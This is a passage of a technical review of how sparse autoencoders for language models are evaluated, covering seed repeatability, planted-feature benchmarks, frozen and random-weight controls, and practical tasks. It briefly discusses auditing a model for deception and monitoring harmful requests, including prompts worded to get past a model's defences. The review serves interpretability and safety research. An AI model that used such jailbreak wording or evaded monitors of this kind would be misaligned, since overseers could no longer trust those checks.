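*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares training runs that used the same data in the same order and differed only in the seed. It pairs latents across runs twice, once by their decoder directions and once by their encoder weights, and counts a latent as shared if both pairings give it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% of latents were shared. In one of 32,000 latents trained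 on the much smaller Pythia-160M, 42% were shared.

Even across nine dictionaries trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and those with more active latents per token overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap.

Many of the latents without a counterpart were still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. The latent it was paired with in the other dictionary fired on single characters or short fragments inside longer words, and their similarity was 0.10. A good autointerp score therefore doesn't show that another run would find the same latent, although shared latents scored higher on average.

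The amount of training data also affects how many latents dictionaries share. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same definition of a shared latent to compare dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, the proportion of shared latents rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction and several other SAEBench scores were already close to the reference at the smaller training sizes, so two dictionaries can get similar scores even when most of their latents differ.

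These percentages may be too high as estimates for independent runs. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples have the same index number in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same weights.

### Consistency as a score

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that papers should routinely report how well a dictionary repeats. Their score is the average similarity of the paired directions:

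consistency = (|cos₁| + |cos₂| + … + |cos_M|) / M

where cosᵢ is the cosine similarity between latent i and its partner. They reached 0.80 with TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and conclude that high consistency is achievable. This doesn't mean that 80% of the latents were shared. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the score would be 0.80, but only half would pass Paulo and Belrose's threshold. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary, ignored the encoder weights and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

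The score partly reflects similarity in meaning. When a language model rated how closely the descriptions of paired latents matched, on a scale of 1 to 10, pairs with a similarity above about 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Consistency also depended on how often a latent fired. Latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the group that fired most often. The average score is therefore least informative about the rare latents that an auditor may need.

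Researchers disagree about which design produces the most repeatable dictionaries. Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent, whereas Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK. One likely reason is that many latents in Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries rarely fired, and such latents lower the average consistency.

Giving every run the same starting point is also an easy way to raise a consistency score without improving the dictionary, so the score is informative only if the runs start independently. Archetypal SAEs, which tie their directions to examples in the training data, had a reputation for stability. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that ordinary TopK SAEs repeated better than archetypal SAEs when every run started from the same cluster centres in the data. On a measure of mismatch between runs in Pythia-160M, where lower is better, TopK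 SAEs scored 0.200 from random starts and 0.112 from the shared start, and archetypal SAEs scored 0.170. The shared start therefore explains the stability. The same problem affects Gemma Scope, whose developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used one seed for all its dictionaries.

### Artefacts or equally valid views

Latents that don't repeat may be artefacts of training that represent nothing in the model. Alternatively, there may be several equally valid ways to divide up the model's activations, and each run settles on one. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, takes the second view of its own dictionaries, whose paired latents had an average similarity of only about 0.35. It argues that many dictionaries can reach the same reconstruction and sparsity. But, as described earlier, a dictionary with the wrong features can also score well on both.

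Song and colleagues show that valid dictionaries can differ from one another. They trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 true features. Each dictionary matched the true features closely, with an average similarity of 0.95, but the dictionaries' similarity to one another was only 0.77. Because there were more latents than true features, each run could represent the same feature differently.

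The most detailed evidence from a language model is in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which compares 96 TopK dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Training on up to 10 billion tokens only reduced the share of these unstable latents to about 8%.

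The unstable latents mostly responded to spelling, such as words starting with "Tro". Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, which fits the view that they are artefacts. But the unstable latents of one run together covered nearly the same region of activation space as those of another, which wouldn't happen if they were pure noise.

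Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern with artificial data in which 80 features each had their own direction and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 nearly every time. The directions they learned in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane was really in the data. The researchers caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

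Few latents were stable in dictionaries trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, though many still had high autointerp scores. Testing for repeatability therefore revealed a failure that was not apparent from the latents' readable descriptions.

The evidence best fits a mixture in which nearly every run finds the same core of latents and the other latents describe real structure in an arbitrary way. The size of the core depends on the model, the dictionary and the test for a match. A latent can repeat across runs and still be wrong, because the training objective favors absorption and composite latents such as "red triangle" every time. These errors could therefore appear in all 96 dictionaries.

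### Relying on a single latent

Suppose an auditor finds a latent that seems to detect deception. If the latent is an artefact, its firing is weak evidence about what the model represents, and the auditor needs other evidence before drawing any conclusion. If it comes from one of several valid ways to divide up the same region, its firing is informative, but its boundaries are arbitrary. Another run might split deception into lies about money and lies about people, or merge it with fiction, so the auditor shouldn't treat the latent's failure to fire as a sign of honesty.

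Failing to find a latent for deception in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. If each training run had an independent 30% chance of producing a recognisable one, the chance that at least one of five dictionaries would contain it is 83%. With a 5% chance per run, that falls to 23%.

An auditor who already has a suspicious latent can check whether it reappears in dictionaries trained from other seeds, as Ghosh and colleagues advise for claims about individual latents. Two latents can share a direction but fire on different inputs, so a similar direction isn't enough to establish a match. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested matches in image models by switching off a latent and, separately, its partner from another run. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first effect.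 Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary size. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners. If language models behave similarly, a monitor or an edit built on one latent may not carry over to a retrained dictionary, even one with an apparent match.

Another option is to pool several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues merged latents from many seeds, removed near-duplicates and built a dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. It scored higher on autointerp (0.850 against 0.818) and lower on TPP (0.090 against 0.107). Both gaps exceed the minimum reliable difference implied by Chanin's figures for a GPT-2 dictionary, but the gaps in single-latent probing and SCR don't.

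Keeping only the latents that recur suits someone who wants latents that other researchers can find again. An auditor searching for an unknown behaviour may do better to keep the unusual latents too, because the evidence that they are unimportant comes from tests that averaged over ordinary text.

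## Tests with a known answer

In some experiments, researchers know in advance which features a dictionary should contain, because they picked a task with clear concepts or generated the activations themselves. In others, they know the dictionary can't have learned much, because they fixed part of it at random or trained it on a model with random weights. These experiments also test the metrics, since a metric that gives a perfect dictionary a poor score, or a random one a high score, is measuring something other than quality.

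### Board games

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small language models trained to predict moves in chess and Othello. The models had seen only written lists of moves, which don't show the board. Even so, 99.8% of the chess model's moves were legal, and linear probes could read the positions of the pieces from both models' activations. Both models therefore seem to represent facts such as "there is a knight on f3", and a good dictionary should have latents for them. Chess has 768 facts of this kind, one for each of 12 types of piece on each of 64 squares, and Othello has 128.

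The researchers used two scores. For coverage, they found the latent that best detects each fact, measured its F1 and averaged the F1 scores. For board reconstruction, they listed every latent that was right about a fact at least 95% of the time when it fired. In new games, they counted a fact as true whenever a latent listed for it fired, and compared the resulting board with the real one.

Splitting a fact between latents lowers coverage without affecting reconstruction. For example, suppose one latent fires on 60% of the positions with a knight on f3, another fires on the remaining 40%, and neither fires at any other time. The better latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, so its F1, and therefore the fact's contribution to coverage, is only 2 × 1 × 0.6/(1 + 0.6) = 0.75. But together the two latents detect every such knight, so the reconstruction is perfect.

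These are the best scores for each method:

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The dictionaries captured most of the board, but few of their latents matched a single fact. Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on the older metrics, loss recovered and L0, but the larger ones had better coverage and reconstruction scores.

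Karvonen and colleagues point out that they chose the facts themselves, so a dictionary gets no credit for representing something they didn't list. The tests also apply only to chess and Othello.

### A dictionary built from labels

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) applied a similar idea to ordinary language. The researchers prompted GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". The answer depends on the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and the order of the two. They used labels for these three attributes to compute a supervised dictionary, then judged SAEs against it. The supervised dictionary shows what a dictionary can achieve on this task, though it isn't a complete list of the model's features.

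One of their tests checks whether a dictionary captures everything the model needs. They replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured how much worse the model performed. They also tried the reverse, giving the model an average activation plus whatever the reconstruction had left out. If the dictionary has captured everything relevant, this remainder should be useless to the model.

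Another test measured control. The researchers removed some active latents and added others to make the model treat Mary as someone else, and counted how many they had to change. They chose the latents separately for each sentence without considering what they meant, so a dictionary could pass even if it divided up the sentence unexpectedly. A separate test checked whether latents matched the three attributes.

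The SAEs had interpretable latents for the task but controlled the model less well than the supervised dictionary did, which a test of interpretability alone would not have shown. SAEs trained on general web text needed more changes per edit than SAEs trained on the task's own sentences.

Makelov and colleagues also found two faults in the task-specific SAEs and reproduced both in toy models. In feature occlusion, the SAE learns only the stronger of two concepts, even when the difference in strength is slight and the model uses both. In over-splitting, the SAE splits an attribute with only two values, such as the order of the names, into many latents with no clear meaning. Occlusion matters for auditing because a concept can affect a model's behaviour without being prominent in its activations.

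### Planted features

Board positions and names are still guesses about what a model uses. With artificial data, researchers choose the features first and generate the activations from them. *SynthSAEBench* does this with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is a random direction, adjusted slightly to reduce its overlap with the others. Each activation vector is a weighted sum of the active features (about 34 on average) plus a constant offset.

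The developers tried to imitate several properties of language. A few features are common and most are rare, with firing rates from 40% to 0.05%. About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when its parent, "dog", is active too. Features that share a parent never occur together, and features are weakly correlated with one another. The developers recommend training dictionaries with only 4,096 latents, since dictionaries for real models probably have fewer latents than the model has features.

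The benchmark measures recovery in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the consistency score described earlier, except that it pairs latents with true features rather than with latents from a second dictionary. The F1 score measures whether latents fire at the right times, treating each latent as a detector of the feature closest to it in direction.

A latent can do well on MCC and badly on F1. Suppose its direction has a similarity of 0.95 to "dog", but it fires on only 60% of dogs because narrower latents have absorbed the rest, and 10% of its firings are false alarms. It contributes 0.95 to the MCC average, but its F1 is 2 × 0.9 × 0.6/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.72.

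A dictionary can score well on either measure while missing many features. Several latents can count as detectors of the same feature, so a dictionary full of copies of one good latent could have a high F1. The benchmark therefore also reports how many different features the latents match. MCC averages over 4,096 pairs, so a dictionary can score a perfect 1 while missing the other 12,288 features, which are probably mostly rare.

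Of the five designs the developers compared, Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but their reconstruction was poor. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but low recovery scores. They choose latents one at a time, always taking the one that best fits what remains unexplained. When the developers put the same features into fewer dimensions, which made the features overlap more, these SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well. They apparently used accidental overlaps between features to rebuild the activations.

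Linear probes trained with labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained information that a simple detector could extract, but the SAEs failed to extract all of it.

### Checking the benchmarks

Chanin, who also co-developed *SynthSAEBench*, used its data to check whether SAEBench metrics track recovery of the true features. He trained 35 SAEs, using five designs at seven L0 values each, and built a perfect dictionary from the first 4,096 true features. He then made artificial versions of k-sparse probing, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR). A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether a certain combination of features is. He couldn't check autointerp or RAVEL because they need real text or a real language model.

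The table shows the rank correlation between each test's scores and MCC for the 35 trained SAEs, using features within the first 4,096. Each setting is the number of latents that the probe uses or the test deletes.

| Test | Low setting | Middle setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for single features (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing for combinations (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
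| TPP (10, 100, 500 deleted) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 deleted) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing tracks recovery reasonably well, but accuracy saturates on easy tests, which can reveal a bad dictionary but can't distinguish between good ones. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

With 10 latents deleted, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, TPP scores had no relationship with MCC. Their correlation with F1 was −0.69, so dictionaries whose latents fired more accurately tended to score worse on TPP. With 500 latents deleted, TPP scores correlated positively with MCC but still negatively with F1.

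At the standard setting of 10 deleted latents, the perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although the metric looks acceptable at this setting when the perfect dictionary is left out. This may be because the perfect dictionary represents the unwanted signal in these tasks with only one or two latents, so most of the 10 deletions remove something else. That would also help explain the negative correlations at higher settings. In real text, a concept like gender may involve more features, so fewer of the 10 deletions may be unrelated to it. But a metric that can rank a perfect dictionary below an imperfect one isn't a safe basis for choosing between designs.

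Chanin repeated the tests on three altered versions of the data. The correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, which he takes as further evidence against SCR. This evidence is much weaker than the results for 35 SAEs, because each version had only five trained SAEs. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the correlation for probing ranged just as widely, from 0.00 to 1.00.

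### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues also used artificial data, but packed the features more densely, with 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, both matching the data. They measured recovery by finding the most similar latent for each true feature, so every missing feature lowers the score, which is not the case for MCC in *SynthSAEBench*.

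When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs each explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8 to any latent in the BatchTopK dictionary. TopK succeeded on the same data, so the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to its strict limit on how many latents it can use for each input, which leaves less room for other solutions.

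In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. Explained variance therefore did not show that one dictionary had found about five times as many features as another.

The experiment shows that explained variance isn't enough evidence of recovery, even when the number of latents and the L0 are exactly right. These percentages aren't estimates for language models, and Korznikov and colleagues found no sign that TopK's advantage carries over to real activations.

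### Whether planted features resemble real ones

*SynthSAEBench* argues that its data is a fair test because it reproduces several patterns from real models: Matryoshka SAEs have good latents despite poor reconstruction, BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally, supervised probes beat SAEs, and a higher L0 raises recall but lowers precision. But the benchmark includes feature hierarchies because researchers had already found that SAEs struggle with them, and the Matryoshka design addresses that problem. Its success on this data is therefore less surprising than it looks. In the benchmark's favour, the overall ranking stayed the same across different hierarchy depths, correlations and firing rates.

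Both artificial data sets assume that every feature is a single fixed direction, which may not be true of all concepts in a language model. *SynthSAEBench* acknowledges this and says that nobody knows the right number of features, amount of overlap or strength of correlation. The paper presents the benchmark as a minimum requirement, since an SAE that fails when its own assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model.

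This argument works only if the artificial task is no harder than the real one. In *SynthSAEBench*, the average feature has a similarity of about 0.15 to its closest neighbour. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, which uses 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the figure is about 0.35. This extra crowding makes their test harder in one respect, although they argue that it is easy because its features are independent.

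Rankings also depend on how the SAEs are trained. In the original *SynthSAEBench* results, Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK and JumpReLU. When Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the same data with their own settings and scored recovery slightly differently, Matryoshka came last and TopK, which the original study had not included, came first. Researchers can therefore disagree about which design is best even when the true features are known, because each experiment tests a particular way of training each design.

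Planted features are more useful for testing metrics. If a metric gives a perfect dictionary a mediocre score on simple data, that score needs a good explanation before anyone relies on the metric for real models. A high score is weaker evidence that the metric works, because real features may differ from planted ones in ways that affect it.

### Dictionaries with frozen parts

On real activations, researchers can't build a perfect dictionary, but they can build deliberately poor ones. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

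- The frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value. The encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
- The nearly frozen decoder lets each direction move, but its cosine similarity to its random start must stay at 0.8 or above.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The main comparison used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of about 74,000 latents with an L0 of 160. In the paper's summary, the restricted versions scored 0.87 on autointerp, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on single-latent probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, the editing test. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these metrics don't guarantee that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

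No single restricted version achieved all three scores. The probing score is from the frozen decoder, and the autointerp and editing scores are from the nearly frozen one. The frozen decoder scored only 0.55 to 0.56 on editing, barely above the 0.5 that an edit with no effect would score. Drawing its random directions to match the overall spread of real activations also raised its probing score. With directions drawn evenly from the whole space, the probing score was 0.67.

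Autointerp and probing also use only the encoder's output, so freezing the decoder doesn't test them directly. Chanin demonstrated this with a trained Gemma Scope dictionary. He shuffled its directions among its latents, which left the firing patterns unchanged, and separately replaced all its weights with random ones while keeping L0 the same. He used a shortened version of SAEBench, so these scores differ slightly from those given earlier:

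| Dictionary | Probing, five latents | Autointerp | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Directions shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| All weights random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the directions ruined editing but had no effect on the other two tests. With random weights, all three scores fell clearly, and the autointerp score dropped to about what a judge would get by always answering that a latent doesn't fire. These metrics can therefore detect a dictionary that has learned nothing, but the frozen-decoder SAEs had learned when to fire.

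The frozen encoder is a better control for autointerp and probing. On autointerp, where guessing scores 0.5, only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. With five latents, its probing accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.85 for the fully trained SAE. Both results suggest training the encoder matters. A random encoder still does better than one might expect, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest this is because some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance.

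### How much a nearly frozen direction can learn

A similarity of 0.8 sounds close to random, but it leaves a lot of room for learning. If r is a latent's random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, the latent can move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

which has length one because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can choose u freely. If the true feature is nearly at right angles to r, as almost every direction is in 2,304 dimensions, the latent can reach a similarity of about 0.6 to the feature. Two random directions in that space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

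Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within 0.8 of any random start is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so the nearly frozen SAE can't match most features closely. Its directions can still be informative, because the learned part of each one can point towards the right feature even though the random part has little overlap with any particular feature.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. The table shows those results alongside the results for the frozen and fully trained SAEs. All the SAEs use the BatchTopK design and starting directions drawn uniformly. The second column follows from the geometry above.

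| Required similarity to random start | Longest learned part | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Editing scores fall slowly as the limit on how far the directions can move tightens, then drop sharply when they can't move at all. We would expect this if the small learned part accounted for most of the score. Korznikov and colleagues instead take the slow decline as evidence that the editing test is insensitive to the quality of the directions. Both readings can be right, because the test detects whether directions contain useful information, but a closer match raises the score little or not at all.

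The claim that the restricted versions "match" trained SAEs is also too strong for the data. In 30 comparisons across three layers in two models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on single-latent probing in 21 and on editing in 20. With only three seeds per version, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that the versions perform equally. In the other two layers, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so the test could hardly have shown an advantage there.

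Even if these objections are right, high scores on autointerp, probing and editing still don't show that a dictionary's directions are close to the model's features, because an SAE that can't get close to most of them can score nearly as well. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the metrics rather than SAEs, and they recommend training the restricted versions alongside any new design. How far a new dictionary outscores these controls is more informative than its score alone.

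### Language models with random weights

A different control is to train the SAE normally on a randomised language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with a copy from before training and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. As a further control, they took a trained model and replaced each token's input vector with a new random one every time the token appeared.

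They scored 100 latents per SAE with fuzzing, a test in which a judge checks whether marked tokens are the ones that make a latent fire. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while scores for the control with changing vectors were near chance. Explained variance also tended to be similar for trained and random models. In the smallest models, the trained version scored more clearly above the random one on fuzzing, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that autointerp separated trained from random one-layer models.

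The descriptions of the random models' latents could have been correct. A random model still turns each word into a consistent pattern of activity, so an SAE can learn to detect the word, as with the random models' latents for "tasks", "small" and "papers". Random weights can also preserve the sparse structure of their input. If the input is a sum of a few feature directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists their strengths, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same few features are active with the same strengths, and only their directions change.

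To look for more abstract latents, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where each p is one token's share of the latent's total activity in its strongest examples. A latent that fires only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four different words has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose through the layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones.

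High entropy alone isn't a sign of quality, because the control with changing vectors also had high entropy and its latents were mostly meaningless. The trained models were distinguished by a group of latents with both high entropy and good fuzzing scores. These latents respond to many different words, but a description can still predict their responses. An average autointerp score would hide them if most of the sampled latents were single-word detectors.

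The board-game results fit this explanation. A dictionary for a random chess model had a reconstruction score of 0.01, compared with 0.85 for the trained model, because no single move in the transcript shows where all the pieces are, and the model has to compute the position from the sequence of moves. But many concepts in language are visible in a single word, so a dictionary can detect them even if the model has computed nothing. A random-model control is therefore most useful for concepts that the model must compute from context.

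A dictionary for a model with random weights could contain a latent that fires on words such as "lie" and "deceive", and that latent could receive an excellent score. An auditor would have better evidence that a model represents deception if a latent fired on deceptive statements containing no such words.

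## Practical tasks against simpler methods

Autointerp, probing and editing scores can stay high even when a dictionary's directions are largely random. Some researchers have therefore compared dictionaries with simpler methods on practical tasks, such as spotting harmful requests or making a model write about a chosen subject.

### The argument for practical tests

Researchers hope that dictionaries will eventually help with ambitious goals, such as telling whether a model is deceiving its developers. Smith and colleagues argued in March 2025 that if this hope is sound, dictionaries should already let people do something they can't easily do otherwise. The test should be a task that "can be described without making any reference to interpretability", with a measurable result and a well-tuned competing method. Detecting harmful requests qualifies, unlike producing readable latents, because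 a company that runs a chatbot wants such requests detected, whatever the method.

Smith and colleagues would have been encouraged if the dictionary had merely come close to the simpler methods' performance while working in a clearly different way, because two methods that make different mistakes can be used to check each other.

A practical test can provide evidence about whether to use a dictionary for a task and about which dictionary is better. Suppose a classifier built on dictionary A scores 0.85, one built on dictionary B scores 0.90, and a linear probe scores 0.95. The probe's higher score suggests that neither dictionary is the right tool for this task. Only the gap between A and B is evidence about which dictionary is better. Most published results compare dictionaries with other methods, so they help decide whether to use a dictionary but not which one.

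### 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a named athlete plays basketball. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and took the activation vector at the last token. To build the SAE classifiers, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between positive and negative examples. They compared these with five standard classifiers that used the raw activations, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks.

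They measured each classifier's AUC, the chance that it gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE classifiers to the options helps a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data, then applies it to new data. They did this because anyone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will sometimes beat the competitors by luck. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.93 on the validation data and the SAE classifier scores 0.94, so the practitioner picks the SAE classifier. If it then scores 0.90 on new data and logistic regression scores 0.92, adding the SAE option has lowered the practitioner's score by 0.02.

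With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUC fell slightly. This didn't surprise Kantamneni and colleagues, because a few meaningful latents should help most when the training data is poor. They therefore made the data worse in three ways: cutting the number of examples to as few as two, varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and mislabeling up to half the examples. For the mislabeled data, they compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression, since a practitioner couldn't trust the validation data either. SAEs didn't meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

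They also tested eight tasks on texts unlike the training data, for example translations or texts with historical figures replaced by cartoon characters. The SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French texts because it didn't fire on the French phrase. A reader couldn't have predicted this from its description, "mentions of living rooms". On two of the tasks, removing latents that a language model judged irrelevant raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the change of texts had lowered it, so the main problem was that relevant latents failed on the new texts.

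The result also depends on how good the competing methods are. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE classifiers that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a random subset of their tasks, the SAE's win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the competing methods still used only the last token. After Kantamneni's team added a competing probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE's win rate fell to 8.7%. (These percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks, although the paper reports 60 tasks.) More than half of the apparent gain came from reading the whole text, which doesn't require a dictionary.

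### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues studied one task in more depth, which was to detect whether a user of Gemma 2 9B was asking for something harmful, whether or not the model complied. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. Some prompts contained wording meant to get a harmful request past the model's defences. Others contained wording that made a harmful-looking request innocent, for instance by asking only how many words it had. Both kinds of wording differed between the training and test prompts.

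A linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. No single latent could separate even the training prompts. With about 20 latents, a classifier did almost perfectly on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the new ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a classifier limited to a few latents would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

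Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do poorly with 20 latents. Or the dictionary may lack some of the relevant concepts or represent them badly. A probe that Smith and colleagues trained on the dictionary's full reconstruction, with no limit on the number of latents, helps separate these explanations. Its AUC was 0.0018 lower than that of a probe on the original activations for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for new ones. The dictionary had therefore discarded information that the original probe needed, and a test on familiar prompts would barely have shown the loss.

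The experiment has two limitations. The linear probe was so close to perfect that no dictionary could have beaten it by a meaningful margin. Smith and colleagues had also used SAE latents to find and remove accidental patterns in the training data, which helped the linear probe too. Still, their result is a good reason for a company that wants to monitor for a known kind of misuse to start with a linear probe. They now doubt that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new data. They mention that Apollo Research, a safety organization, also found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

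### Steering and detection in AxBench

Steering means changing a model's activations as it generates text so that the text expresses a chosen concept. With an SAE, the usual way is to add a multiple of one latent's direction. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other methods for 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Its concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that was supposed to represent it. The competing methods learned from 144 generated examples per concept.

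To test steering, they gave the model ordinary instructions and had a language model rate each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F). They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a 0 on any of the three makes the whole score 0. This matters because pushing harder on a latent eventually makes the model ignore the instruction or repeat itself. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used half the instructions to choose how hard to push and measured the score on the other half.

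| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
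| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means, one of the simplest methods available, beat the SAE on both tasks. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction.

The two SAE rows show how much the descriptions matter. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the latent, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about nine-tenths of the gap to the best method. Most of the SAE's failure at detection came from descriptions that didn't match their latents. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the published descriptions often focus on particular words and miss broader ideas. But counting words did almost as well as the better-chosen latents, so the detection task may be too easy to show what a dictionary adds.

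Choosing latents with labels didn't improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but the worst of those shown for steering, so a direction that detects a concept well can still be poor at producing it.

### Choosing latents for their effects

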